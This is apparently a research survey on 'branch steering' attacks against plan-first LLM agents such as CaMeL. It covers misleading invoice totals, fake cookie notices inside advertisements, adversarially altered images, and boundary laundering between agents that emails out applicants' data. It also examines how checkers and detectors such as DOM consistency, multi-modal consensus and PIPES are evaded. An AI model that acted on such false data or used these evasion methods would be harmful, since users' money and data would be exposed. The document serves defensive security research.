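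Zingrillo and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of how COBRA works but can't read or change the plan for the current task, or adjust the attack to fit it. This follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a convention in security research that a system should remain secure when its design is public. Their attacker may also control the descriptions and outputs of MCP tools on a compromised or unapproved server. These outputs can enter a plan in the same way as text on a page.

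The two sets of assumptions are closer than they seem, because an attacker who can't read a plan can still predict parts of it. How much the attacker must predict depends on what the attack targets. A false invoice total works only if the plan contains a specific test, which occurs in one kind of task. A fake cookie notice requires much less prediction, because the perception model answers each `find` call from whatever is on the screen then, whichever step the agent has reached.

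Longer plans give attackers more opportunities, since every function that retrieves information from the environment is a possible point of attack. Foerster and colleagues make this point about their own design. However, the attacker has to affect a call that the agent reaches, and many calls belong to fallbacks that a given run never uses.

### What each goal requires of the plan

An attacker who can steer a plan is limited to what the plan makes possible. Foerster and colleagues set out six goals and what each would require:

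| Attacker's goal | What the plan must already contain | What the attacker must do |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect the agent to the attacker's site | A search for a predictable element, such as a cookie notice | Mislead one `find` call |
| Make the agent click an element of the attacker's choice | A search for an element to click | Mislead the call, with an altered image if an obvious imitation won't work |
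| Make the task fail | A search whose wrong result leads to a dead end | Mislead one `find` call |
| Transfer money or submit a form | The transfer or submission itself | Mislead at least two calls consistently, while the user is logged in |
| Steal data | A step that reads data and a later step that sends it | Mislead both steps, to choose the data and its destination |
| Add an action that is absent from the plan | No plan makes this possible | Impossible under control-flow integrity |

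This ranking comes from reasoning about the structure of plans, not from measuring how often each goal succeeds. Foerster and colleagues built two attacks, which cover redirection and a click on a chosen element. They did not test payment or data theft.

The first three goals in the table need only routine steps, so an attacker can pursue them against many kinds of task. Making a task fail brings the attacker no direct gain, but a company might want agents to fail on a rival's website. Diverting a payment is harder because the user must already have asked for one. The attacker might have to manipulate both the call that fills in the recipient and the call that locates the confirm button, so that their answers fit together. The agent must also be logged in then, and the attacker can't observe whether it is. Data theft requires a plan that reads something and then sends something, which Foerster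 and colleagues consider uncommon outside narrow uses.

Some attacks need only one falsehood, so the need to coordinate several does not always protect the agent. The misleading invoice needs only one because the supplier wants the agent to press the real Approve button, so the call that locates the button can work normally. Bob's document also needs only one false value, the address, if the attacker is content with the document the user was already sending. An attacker needs several coordinated falsehoods when they want to choose more than the plan leaves open at a single point.

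A single answer can also carry private data. In an earlier paper on the dual-LLM design, Dongol assumes that an attacker can make the perception model's answer depend on everything in the query, including secrets. Suppose a plan gives the model a private calendar and a stranger's email, asks it for a reply, and sends that reply to the stranger. The email could make the model include calendar details in its answer, which the plan would then send to the stranger. The plan still has to contain the reading and sending steps, as the ranking requires, but the attacker has to corrupt only one call.

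The benchmark by Zingrillo and colleagues counts an attack as successful when one targeted harmful action breaks the limits that should apply at that point, whether or not the attacker completes a longer scheme. Its results therefore don't show how hard coordination is.

The last row of the table also depends on what counts as an action. An attacker can't add a `click` to a plan that has none, but almost every computer-use plan contains clicks, and a click's effect depends on its target. If an attacker moves the target of a planned click, the agent still makes only planned calls, but the result may be something neither the user nor the planner intended. The harm depends on what is under the pointer and which accounts the user is logged in to.

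## Why separating instructions from data does not prevent it

The supplier with the misleading invoice got its payment approved without adding a step to the plan. The dual-LLM design stops attackers from adding steps, and the case for it rests on two premises:

1. The planner writes the whole plan before any part of the agent reads untrusted data.
2. The interpreter runs only actions that the plan contains.

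So untrusted data can't add an action. This holds even if an attacker controls every word the perception model outputs, because the argument doesn't depend on any model behaving well.

The agent can still take the wrong planned action, because untrusted values can decide which one runs. Peters-Gill and colleagues allow for this by defining a control-flow plan as a program, written in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, as a function of the values the tools return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it keeps to such a plan and only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, shaped the plan.

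The request u determines a function fᵤ, and the agent's actions are fᵤ(r), where r is the set of values returned while the plan runs. An attacker can't change fᵤ but may be able to change r. In the invoice example, fᵤ(480) is "approve" and fᵤ(4,800) is "send to the manager". Control-flow integrity guarantees that the agent does fᵤ(r) for some r, but it doesn't guarantee that r is true. Fixing the plan fixes the agent's behaviour only if fᵤ gives the same actions for every r.

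Untrusted data can't affect which program CaMeL runs, but it can affect which part of the program runs. Papers on agent security sometimes blur this distinction. For example, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, write that CaMeL prevents untrusted data "from affecting program flow", and they credit it with full data-flow integrity. They also use "data-flow integrity" more narrowly, for rules about where a value may go, such as keeping passwords out of outgoing email. An agent could obey every such rule and still approve the wrong invoice.

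Foerster and colleagues point out that writing the plan first also lets a person inspect it before it runs. Inspection would catch a planner's mistake, but not branch steering. A reviewer would find nothing wrong with the invoice plan, which does what the user asked as long as the total is correct.

### The same gap in ordinary software

Security researchers encountered this problem in ordinary programs about twenty years earlier. Many attacks on C programs exploit memory bugs that let an attacker overwrite data a running program is using. Attackers usually targeted control data, such as the address where the program continues after finishing a function. An attacker who changes that address can make the program run other code. Control-flow integrity, in its original sense, blocks this by confining the program to a set of permitted paths.

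*Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (Chen et al., 2005) showed that an attacker could do just as much damage without touching control data. One target was an SSH server, which lets people log in to a computer remotely. Its variable `authenticated` stayed at 0 until the user gave a correct password. Chen and colleagues used a known memory bug to change it. The server rejected their password but then checked the variable, which was no longer 0, and opened a session with full administrator rights. The server ran only its own code, taking a branch that its programmers had written for legitimate users.

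Chen and colleagues built similar attacks on FTP, web and Telnet servers. Some changed a user's identity number, and others changed the setting that tells a web server which programs it may run. They suspected that attackers rarely used such methods because hijacking control flow was easier and required less knowledge of the particular program. They expected attackers to switch once defences blocked control-flow hijacking. The same may be true of agents. A planted instruction can work on many agents, while branch steering requires some idea of the plan, so attackers have little reason to use it while ordinary prompt injection still works.

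In the survey *Non-control-Data Attacks and Defenses*, Chong (2025) attributes researchers' recent interest in non-control-data attacks to the growing number of defences against control-flow hijacking, and considers the threat still not adequately addressed.

Stricter control-flow integrity still left programs open to attack. In *Control-Flow Bending* (2015), Carlini, Barresi and colleagues considered an ideal version that permits a jump within a program only if some legitimate run makes the same jump. This was stricter than anything they knew how to build, yet powerful attacks remained possible in five of the six real programs they examined. Adding a protected record of where each function must return stopped attackers from running arbitrary code in three of the six. The paper also defines a "data-only" attack, in which the program executes exactly the same sequence of instructions as in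 some legitimate run. The misleading invoice closely resembles this, because the log of the plan's calls can match the log for a small, legitimate invoice.

The comparison holds in that data can still determine which permitted path is taken, but it fails on how the false value gets in. The attack on the SSH server changed a variable that no incoming message should have been able to change. *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity* (Castro, Costa and Harris, 2006) bases a defence on this. For each place where a program reads a value, the compiler lists the instructions that could legitimately have written it. A table records which instruction last wrote to each memory location, and the program stops if that instruction isn't on the list.

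Only two instructions may write to `authenticated`: the one that sets it to 0 at the start, and the one that runs after a successful login. The routine that receives messages isn't on the list, so the attack fails. The method raises no false alarms, though it made processor-heavy test programs take 44 to 103 per cent longer on average.

This check would not stop the invoice attack, because the plan tells the perception model to supply `total`, and it did. The false value arrived by the permitted route, so a defence has to consider who wrote the number on the page, or whether it is true. The supplier also exploits no software bug by writing "$480", so changing the programming language would not help, whereas a memory-safe language would have prevented the SSH attack.

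In another respect, agents are safer than C programs. A large C program includes general-purpose library functions, and Carlini and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the inputs to one of these functions can make it perform almost any computation. A plan contains only the actions that the planner wrote for one task. Computer-use agents lose part of this advantage because `click` is also a general-purpose operation.

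### When protected agents work together

Separation can also fail to stop new actions if one of its assumptions is false. Peters-Gill and colleagues found this in systems where a main agent, the orchestrator, delegates parts of a task to other agents, each of which treats the orchestrator's message as its user's request.

In their demonstration, an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent each ran CaMeL with OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The user asked the orchestrator to send Julie a Slack message summarising all job applicants' details. The database agent fetched the details, and the orchestrator summarised them and asked the notification agent to send the summary. To simulate an attack, the researchers put an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

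The orchestrator and the database agent followed the same plans they would have without the attack, since neither planner saw what was in the database. But the orchestrator's program pasted the summary, including the planted instruction, into its message to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole message as a trusted request and added an email to its plan. The agent then followed that plan and sent the applicants' details to the outside address.

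Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because untrusted data becomes trusted by crossing from one agent to another. The notification agent's planner had read untrusted data before writing its plan, so the argument for separation no longer applied to it. They also prove that a system of two or more agents can't guarantee control-flow integrity, even if each agent has it individually. The proof assumes that at least one tool returns untrusted data, and that users can ask for any tool's result to go into a request to another agent.

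Multi-CaMeL splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of named values. The receiving planner receives the instruction but not the values, which its program can fetch later. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It also passes on the values' provenance labels so the receiving agent can still apply rules about where the data may go.

To test this, they built MultiAgentDojo, a version of AgentDojo that divides each set of tools among two to four agents under an orchestrator. Each figure below is the attack success rate over 949 attempts.

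| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against individual CaMeL involved boundary laundering. The 12.9 per cent average comes mostly from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both old models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attacks adapted to the model might still succeed.

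The team measured how much the defenses reduced usefulness on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work. Running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by an average of 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by a further 0.85.

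The attacks in MultiAgentDojo are planted instructions, so the zeros in the table don't show that multi-CaMeL stops branch steering. The researchers state that untrusted data can still steer a system among the branches of its plan. For example, an orchestrator's plan might send another agent one request if a tool returns a certain value and a different request otherwise. Whoever controls the value chooses which request is sent, but control-flow integrity still holds because both requests were in the plan.

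Multi-CaMeL's ban on untrusted data in instructions has a related weakness. CaMeL's interpreter can fail to track influence that passes through a choice of branch, so a value can keep a trusted label even though an untrusted condition helped determine it. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw, so the ban may not always work.

### Attacks with no instruction to ignore

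GPT-5.5's result suggests that developers are getting better at training models to ignore planted instructions. This training should also help against branch steering that uses hidden text to tell the perception model what to report. But it is unlikely to help against the misleading invoice, which contains no instructions.

Qu and colleagues call this kind of influence *judgment manipulation*. In one of their examples, an agent reviewing a scientific paper reads in it that leading experts admire the work. In another, a shopping agent reads planted product reviews. Both agents have to read this material to do their jobs, and it affects their decisions even though neither agent mistakes it for a command.

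Wang and colleagues tested eight defences against both kinds of attack, using GPT-4o-mini. Progent and MELON, which check an agent's actions, stopped almost all attacks that switched the agent to an unauthorised tool, but did little against false facts that changed a branch or an argument. They check whether an action is allowed, and a steered agent takes an allowed action for a bad reason. The result is only indirect evidence about training, since GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model and none of the eight defences retrained it.

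### Plans without branches

Branch steering can't work on a plan with no branches, but an agent with such a plan can't do much. Even the plans written with the generic prompt, which had some branches, solved less than a third as many OSWorld tasks as CaMeL-NOVA did.

Wang and colleagues reviewed 41 published defences and judged that 34 could not handle tasks in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. They argue that standard security benchmarks do not reveal this limitation. The user's request fully specifies most of the tasks in those benchmarks, so a defence can score well by making the agent disregard whatever it reads. In their own tests, which require the agent to choose its next step based on what it finds, an agent protected by Progent completed fewer than 30 per cent of tasks when it was not under attack.

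Sometimes the user asks for a branch that depends on the data, such as approving small invoices and sending large ones to the manager. If the planner can't write that branch, it has to refuse the task or ask the user to decide on every invoice. Banning branches also wouldn't prevent false arguments, such as the wrong address for Bob.

### People are fooled by false data too

A clerk who read only the summary would also approve the misleading invoice. Businesses have always faced this risk, so what matters is whether using an agent makes it worse.

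Isolation makes it harder for an agent to notice that something is wrong. A clerk who saw "$4,800" on the other tab could stop and ask about it. The planner never sees either tab, so the plan can react to a discrepancy only if the planner included a check for one. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw this happen without any attacker. Some agents couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, so they returned data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The orchestrator's program, written beforehand, sometimes continued as if the data were correct.

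Agents are also more predictable than people. CaMeL-NOVA routinely looks for cookie notices, whereas a person who has just dismissed one might be suspicious of another inside an advertisement. A page that fools one copy of an agent will probably fool many others, so an attacker can reuse it. Some attacks, such as changes to an image calculated to mislead a perception model, don't need to fool people.

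This consistency can also help the defender. Once a developer has made the agent compare every summary with the payment record, it will still do so on the thousandth invoice, when a clerk might not. Foerster and colleagues tested their attacks only on agents, so their results don't show how much more easily an agent is fooled than a person.

### How strict data-flow integrity can be

Requiring an agent to have data-flow integrity as well as control-flow integrity would, if taken literally, rule out even useful responses to accurate data. fᵤ(r) would have to equal fᵤ(r′) for any two sets of values, r and r′, that untrusted sources could supply, so the agent would have to treat every invoice alike.

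Computer scientists call a closely related property *noninterference*. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a version of it by Garby and colleagues. For an agent, it would mean that changing the untrusted inputs never changes the probabilities of its actions and outputs, except by preventing the program from finishing. Multi-CaMeL doesn't have this property, because untrusted data can select a branch. An agent with it would be immune to branch steering, but couldn't act on anything it read from an untrusted source.

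Qu and colleagues propose a weaker condition, which they call *judgment integrity*. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted material that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. Let δ be any change to the material that leaves the correct answer the same. The condition is

J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d),

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the change made. The agent may respond to a different amount payable, but not to a paragraph praising the supplier.

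This works well when hidden text makes the perception model misreport an honest invoice, because the text doesn't change the correct answer. The misleading summary is harder to classify because it depends on what d contains. If d includes the payment record, the false "$480" doesn't change the correct answer, which is still to send the invoice to the manager. But if d is only the summary, the agent can't reach that answer however well it reasons.

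There is also no known way to guarantee judgment integrity. Other defences keep untrusted data away from the choice of tools or track it with labels. In branch steering, the agent needs the untrusted data as evidence for its decision. Qu and colleagues accept that current systems can't fully meet their conditions, but defend the conditions as a standard for comparing defences.

Zingrillo and colleagues define data-flow integrity strictly, but their defence, COBRA, lets an untrusted value select a branch or fill in an argument if the resulting action stays within limits set before the agent reads anything untrusted. A false "sold out" notice could therefore still make the agent order the ink from another seller, if the plan allowed purchases from that seller.

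## Two demonstrated attacks and the cross-checks tried against them

Foerster and colleagues built two attacks against CaMeL-NOVA. Both make `find`, the call that locates an element on the screen, return the wrong position. In the first, an advertisement imitates a cookie notice, and the model returns the position of the fake button. In the second, an advertisement with altered pixels makes the model return the position of the wrong link, with a plausible reason for choosing it. In both, the attacker controls only an advertising space on someone else's page. The researchers also tried two ways of checking the model's answers, but neither reliably stopped the attacks.

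### A cookie notice inside an advertisement

Many websites ask European visitors to accept cookies before they can use the page. CaMeL-NOVA's browsing plans include a routine for dismissing these notices, and the attacker's advertisement looks like one of them. When the routine runs, the perception model is supposed to locate the accept button but returns a point inside the advertisement. The interpreter clicks there, and the browser opens the site the advertisement links to.

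The attack worked when the agent had no further defence. Foerster and colleagues report that it succeeded every time the plan's cookie routine closely resembled their standard example. They expect the same weakness in any routine that most plans must run early, such as checking a login or closing a welcome screen.

The same trick can work on the agent several times in one task, because the routine runs the same way wherever it occurs. The plan's only short-term memory is its variables. GPT-5's plan for the natural products database records whether it has found a cookie button, but it uses a new variable for each of its three checks. Dismissing a notice on one page therefore doesn't make the agent more likely to question a notice on the next.

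Checking for a changed screen after each click doesn't help either, because opening the attacker's site changes the screen and the misdirected click counts as a success. GPT-5's plan is also weak because it describes the starting page before dealing with cookies and relies on that description afterwards. If the first cookie click led to the attacker's site, the agent would still take the branch for an open website, look for a search box there and type in the user's query.

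Foerster and colleagues extended the attack in two ways. In the first, the fake notice leads to an intermediate site, where the agent finds another fake notice at its next cookie check and follows it to the final destination. This works on tasks involving more than two web pages, since their plans contain several cookie checks. In the second, the attacker places the notice on a page that the agent will probably reach later, so the diversion happens deep into the task and is harder to spot.

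The attack is limited to browser tasks in places where privacy law has made cookie notices common. It also only redirects the agent, which the researchers rank among the easier goals. Any further harm depends on what the agent does on the attacker's site as it follows the rest of its plan.

### An altered image

The second attack uses the same task, which starts at drugs.com. The planner calls the perception model to locate "Natural Product Database". An advertising banner at the top of the page contains what looks like random speckle to a person. The perception model returns the position of a link to a particular drug, with the explanation that the drug counts as a natural product, and the agent clicks the link. Foerster and colleagues suggest that a pharmaceutical company could use such an attack to bring agents to its product pages.

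The link is a genuine part of the site and lies outside the advertisement, so a rule against clicking advertisements would not have prevented the attack. The attack also gets past CaMeL-NOVA's check of the perception model's stated reasoning, because the altered image changes both the reasoning and the position.

The task may have made the deception easier. The database is several clicks from the starting page, which has no link with that name. The model therefore had to pick a related link or report that it had found nothing, and a wrong link is harder to recognise when no link is clearly right.

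There is less evidence for this attack than for the fake notice. Foerster and colleagues show one example on one page and give no success rate. They computed the alteration for UI-TARS-1.5-7B using its public weights, and left attacking several perception models at once to future work.

### Checking one reading against another

Both defences are based on an idea from fault-tolerant computing. In *N-version programming*, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis described in 1978, a system runs several independently written programs for the same job and compares their outputs, treating a disagreement as a sign of a fault. A related method, *data diversity*, runs one program on different forms of the same input. Foerster and colleagues treat each answer from the perception model as possibly faulty and look for a second source to check it against.

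How much a second checker helps depends on how the system combines the verdicts. Suppose two checkers each catch 60 per cent of attacks and wrongly flag 10 per cent of harmless screens, and their mistakes are independent. (These figures are invented.)

| Rule for stopping the agent | Attacks caught | Harmless screens flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Either checker raises an alarm | 1 − 0.4² = 84% | 1 − 0.9² = 19% |
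| Both checkers raise an alarm | 0.6² = 36% | 0.1² = 1% |

An attacker can look for a page that both checkers misread. Assuming that the checkers' errors are independent is therefore much less safe here than for hardware that fails at random, where the assumption is reasonable.

The first defence, *DOM consistency*, compares the perception model's answer with the DOM, the browser's structured description of the page. Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the DOM and judges whether an attack is under way. If the advertiser has supplied only a picture, the screenshot shows a cookie notice where the DOM lists an advertisement, and this mismatch can expose the fake. But some advertising formats also let the advertiser supply part of the page's structure, so the advertiser can make the DOM agree with the picture and defeat the check.

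The second defence, *multi-modal consensus*, keeps the DOM check and adds another model, GPT-5, which checks the raw screenshot. Both models receive the same instructions, which focus on attacks hidden in advertisements. GPT-5 has to classify a cookie notice as genuine or fake from its appearance, and a good imitation shows few signs of being fake. Foerster and colleagues found they couldn't make the defence reliable against imitations without also disrupting harmless tasks.

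The altered image got past both checks, even when the researchers tuned them so strictly that false alarms became very common. The DOM looked normal, and the screenshot showed a speckled banner. The perception model's output contained a real link and a sensible reason for choosing it.

GPT-5 only judged whether it was looking at an attack. In N-version programming, it would have searched for the database itself, and the system would have compared the position it found with the one UI-TARS found. A model that searched independently might well have disagreed with UI-TARS, since the researchers had computed the alteration for UI-TARS alone. However, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) found in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that images altered with the help of open models can also mislead closed commercial ones,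 at least when the task is to describe a picture.

### What the detection figures mean

Foerster and colleagues tested each check on ten runs of the cookie attack and on 17 harmless tasks, eight of them in the Chrome browser. The last two rows of the table cover the 17 harmless tasks, with up to five attempts at each task.

| | DOM consistency | Multi-modal consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Fake notice used in the test | Picture only | Advertiser also supplies page structure |
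| Recorded detections | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| False alarms, all tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| False alarms, Chrome | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| False alarms, other applications | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Tokens, compared with the undefended agent | 4.99 times | 6.57 times |
| Cost of outside models | $11.57 | $18.37 |

Without either check, the last two figures were 1.88 times and $5.40, so the checks cost more than the rest of the defence.

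The detection figures don't show which check is better, because each was tested against a different attack, and multi-modal consensus was tested against the harder one. The samples are also tiny. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10, and about 7 to 50 per cent for 4 in 17.

It is also unclear what the researchers counted as a detection. Their results table calls the figures true positive rates, and the main text describes them as the rate of flagging attacks, which suggests that a checker raised an alarm in six runs and in five. But the appendix section on the true positive rate instead explains why some attacks failed. Some plans searched the DOM for a button, found none in a picture-only advertisement, and so never clicked it. Those plans avoided the attack without any help from the checker.

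If the figures count alarms, the attack succeeded in at most four of ten runs against DOM consistency and at most five of ten against multi-modal consensus, since some runs without an alarm may have failed for other reasons. If they count every run in which the attack failed, it succeeded in exactly four and five of ten, and the checkers caused only some of the failures. Either way, DOM consistency caught at most six attacks in ten and multi-modal consensus at most five, and both may have caught far fewer.

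The paper is also inconsistent about the picture-only advertisement. The main text says DOM consistency blocks it, which would suggest detection in all ten runs instead of six. The paper reports only that the attack succeeds without a defence and gives no count for ten comparable runs with the checks switched off, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The false-alarm counts are totals over up to five attempts at each task. On the first attempt in Chrome, DOM consistency raised no false alarms and multi-modal consensus raised two. If one checker's alarm is enough to stop the agent, adding a checker can't reduce the number of false alarms on the same runs, so the drop from four to three probably reflects chance differences between runs.

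### Coverage and false alarms

In Chrome, every false alarm was a genuine cookie notice that a checker flagged as fake. The only false alarm outside the browser was a spreadsheet cell that the DOM checker flagged as a malicious overlay. Foerster and colleagues think the screenshot checker was better at distinguishing real notices from fake ones, probably because a screenshot contains more information than the structured description of the page.

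The checkers made these errors even though the researchers had told them exactly what to look for. The narrow instructions also explain why the checkers raised so few false alarms in other applications, since they had little reason to suspect anything outside a web page. When the researchers tried to cover more kinds of attack, the agent became significantly less useful.

An agent makes many observations during a task, so even a small false-alarm rate adds up. If each check wrongly stopped the agent 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, a run with 20 checks would end in a false alarm 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 per cent of the time. Making the checkers less sensitive would reduce false alarms but let more fakes through.

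A much larger experiment ran into the same trade-off. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, tested pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, on agents that work without a fixed plan. Like the fake cookie notice, these pop-ups look harmless, and the screenshot doesn't show where their buttons lead. A detector called WARD-2B barely reduced the attacks' success. The researchers then retrained it on their own attack pages and compared the two versions:

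| | Original detector | Retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, agents that see only screenshots | 91.5% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks, agents that also receive a list of page elements | 87.0% | 0.0% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups, screenshots only | 1.1% | 38.9% |
| False alarms on harmless versions of the pop-ups, with page elements | 1.1% | 76.7% |

The false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups from another benchmark also rose, from zero to more than 40 per cent for both kinds of agent. The retrained detector seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Its perfect score applies to the benchmark's fixed attack pages, not to pages rewritten to evade it.

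SnapGuard, another detector in the study, held the fixed attacks to 24.3 per cent success against agents that see only screenshots. When Zhang and colleagues let an attacker revise each page up to ten times using SnapGuard's feedback, success rose to 78.3 per cent. Zingrillo and colleagues, who built the STEER-Bench tests for branch steering, point out that this kind of detection depends on a model or classifier recognising the attack.

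### Searching only for real buttons

The runs in which a plan avoided the fake notice suggest a simpler defence. The `find_element_by_text` call searches the DOM and can be limited to certain types of element, such as buttons. A picture of a button isn't a button in the DOM, so the search returns nothing and the agent has no position to click. Foerster and colleagues suggest that restricting searches this way, instead of searching the whole screen or DOM, would give tighter control over what reaches the plan.

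This restriction doesn't require a model to recognise an attack, but it protects the agent only if the plan doesn't fall back on the picture. GPT-5's plan tries the visual search first for each wording, so it may click the fake before it searches the DOM. The Gemini 3 Pro plan for the same task, which Foerster and colleagues judged the weaker of the two, searches the DOM for a real button first. On a page with a genuine cookie notice, that order could stop the agent from clicking a fake that appears only as a picture. But if the fake is the only notice, the DOM search fails and the plan turns to the visual search, which finds the fake.

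Removing the visual fallback would close this gap but make the agent somewhat less useful, since a visual search can return a related element when nothing matches the description exactly. Limiting the DOM search to buttons would also miss the links that some sites use for accepting cookies, and it would not stop an advertiser who can put a real button in the page's structure.

The restriction might do more against the altered image, since a DOM search doesn't use the pixels. In the drugs.com example, though, no link had the requested name, so a strict search would probably have found nothing, forcing the plan to use another approach. Foerster and colleagues propose the restriction as future work and haven't measured its effect.

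### False observations in agents without a fixed plan

Researchers have since studied similar deceptions in agents that choose each action after seeing the last result. A false observation can lead these agents to take any action available to them, whereas branch steering can only exploit what the plan already contains.

In *When Agents See Differently*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied phone apps that their publishers had altered to mislead agents. The attacks exploit differences between what an agent receives and what a person notices. A screenshot may include text too faint for most people to see, or the part of the display behind the camera cutout. The descriptions that apps provide for screen readers can also contain false statements that never appear on the screen.

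The researchers added a harmless decoy button to each of 13 apps, with misleading text that made pressing it seem necessary or helpful. They fixed the text before testing it with instructions they had not used to design it. When the researchers altered only the agents' input, agents chose the decoy as their first action in an average of 77.4 per cent of cases across five agent systems and three models. With working versions of the altered apps, agents pressed it within five steps in 67.2 per cent of cases.

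In the accompanying study, 186 people looked at screenshots and nine used an app on their own phones, and none of them noticed the faint text unprompted. Even after the researchers told the screenshot group where to look, 37.1 per cent couldn't see it. A user watching the agent work would therefore be unlikely to catch this kind of manipulation.

In a test with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the agent pressed the decoy more often when it reasoned more. Among tasks the app supported, it did so in 43.3 per cent at the lowest reasoning setting and 79.1 per cent at the highest. Li and colleagues suggest that a model that reasons longer may return to the false information repeatedly and treat it as evidence.

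The attacker in this study is the app's publisher, who is much stronger than an advertiser because they control the whole app. They control both the picture and the structured description, so comparing the two would offer little protection. Some of the planted text also tells the agent what to press, which is closer to ordinary prompt injection than to branch steering. But if an agent with a fixed plan checked whether the user had to sign in first, a false message could still make it take the wrong branch.

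An attacker may not need to predict the user's exact task. In the study, one fixed set of alterations per app misled agents on many tasks that the attacker hadn't seen, including requests that the app couldn't fulfil. The fake cookie notice doesn't depend on predicting the task either.

*PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) proposes a defence for agents that receive data from tools. In its example, a user asks for noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. One restaurant is rated 3.9, but its owner claims a rating of 4.9 in a field meant for descriptive tags. The agent accepts the claim and orders there instead of from a rival rated 4.5. A guard that reviews the agent's actions approves the order because the user asked for the highest-rated restaurant.

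PIPES examines the data before the agent sees it. A language model applies two tests to each part of a tool's response:

- **Prior expectation:** does the part contain the kind of information that belongs there? A restaurant's tags may describe its food but shouldn't announce a rating.
- **Provenance:** does the part contradict something from a more trusted source? A restaurant owner can't overrule the platform's own rating.

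For narrow fields such as tags, the developer specifies the expected content and source in advance. Emails and web pages can contain almost anything, so PIPES bases the expectation on what the agent was doing. If the agent opened an inbox to find a login code from GitHub, a message from someone else offering a code would fail both tests. In the experiments, PIPES removed every part that failed either test.

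The attacker in these experiments could change one part of one response, had ten attempts, and could see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. Averaged over six sets of tasks, PIPES cut the attack success rate from 84.7 to 2.3 per cent with Gemma 4 31B as the agent, and from 21.6 to 1.1 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents performed slightly better on harmless tasks with PIPES than without it, whereas the screenshot checkers had high false-alarm rates. This is probably because PIPES has more information to use. It checks whether a source is entitled to make a claim, and it can identify the source of many parts of the data before reading their content.

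A screenshot doesn't record who supplied each part of it. For web pages, PIPES relies on ordinary code that divides the HTML by source. If this code correctly marks an advertisement, PIPES could reject a "sold out" notice inside it, because an advertiser has no authority over another shop's stock. Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test what happens when an attacker corrupts the information about sources, which is close to what the more capable fake cookie notice does to the DOM. They also didn't test PIPES on an agent with a fixed plan, although such an agent could in principle use it to screen data before its perception model reads it.

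PIPES doesn't check whether a statement is true. A false value can pass if it is the right kind of information, comes from the expected source and doesn't contradict anything from a more trusted source. The "$480" on the misleading invoice meets all three conditions when the agent reads only the summary. It is a total in the place for a total, it comes from the supplier who is supposed to state it, and the agent has read nothing from a more trusted source that contradicts it.

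## Tracking the origin of data and verifying plans before they run

A provenance label could show that the supplier wrote the 480 in the invoice plan's `total`. CaMeL's interpreter attaches such a label to each value and checks the labels before each tool call.

### CaMeL's labels and policies

Nikolaou and colleagues, who built their system CaMeLoT on CaMeL's code, describe two parts of a label. *Sources* records where a value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. For a calendar event, the readers are the user and the people invited. Trust can differ from field to field. For example, an event's description is trusted only if the user wrote it.

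A policy is a short Python function that a developer writes for a tool. Before the tool runs, the interpreter passes it the call's arguments and their labels, and the function either allows the call or refuses it with a reason. One policy for AgentDojo's banking tasks allows a password change only if the new password came from a trusted source. A similar policy on outgoing mail would stop the agent from sending Bob's document to an address that a stranger had written in the meeting notes, or even to Bob's real address if the agent had found it there.

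Labels on a call's arguments don't cover the agent's choice of branch. Suppose the agent approves an invoice by calling the accounts system's `approve_invoice(1042)`. The user supplied 1042, so the argument is trusted. The supplier's figure determines whether the agent makes the call, but it isn't one of the call's arguments.

CaMeL's interpreter has two modes that treat this case differently, according to Dongol. In NORMAL mode, labels follow only the data, so the approval goes ahead. In STRICT mode, values also receive the labels of the conditions that control them, so anything computed inside `if total <= 500` counts as partly the supplier's. Suppose the policy for approvals refuses anything with the supplier's label, while the policy for sending an invoice to the manager accepts any label:

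| Invoice | NORMAL mode | STRICT mode |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, small | Approved | Refused |
| Honest, large | Sent to manager | Sent to manager |
| Misleading | Approved | Refused |

STRICT mode stops the misleading invoice, but it also stops every small, honest one, because their labels are identical. The agent can then only send invoices to the manager, including the small ones the manager wanted to stop seeing.

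Labels that record which field a value came from would help, because the supplier filled in both the summary and the payment record, and a label that records only the author can't distinguish them. A policy could then accept a total from the payment record, since a supplier who understated that figure would be paid less. Someone would have to work out which fields to trust for each kind of decision before the agent meets an attacker.

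### The branch that doesn't run

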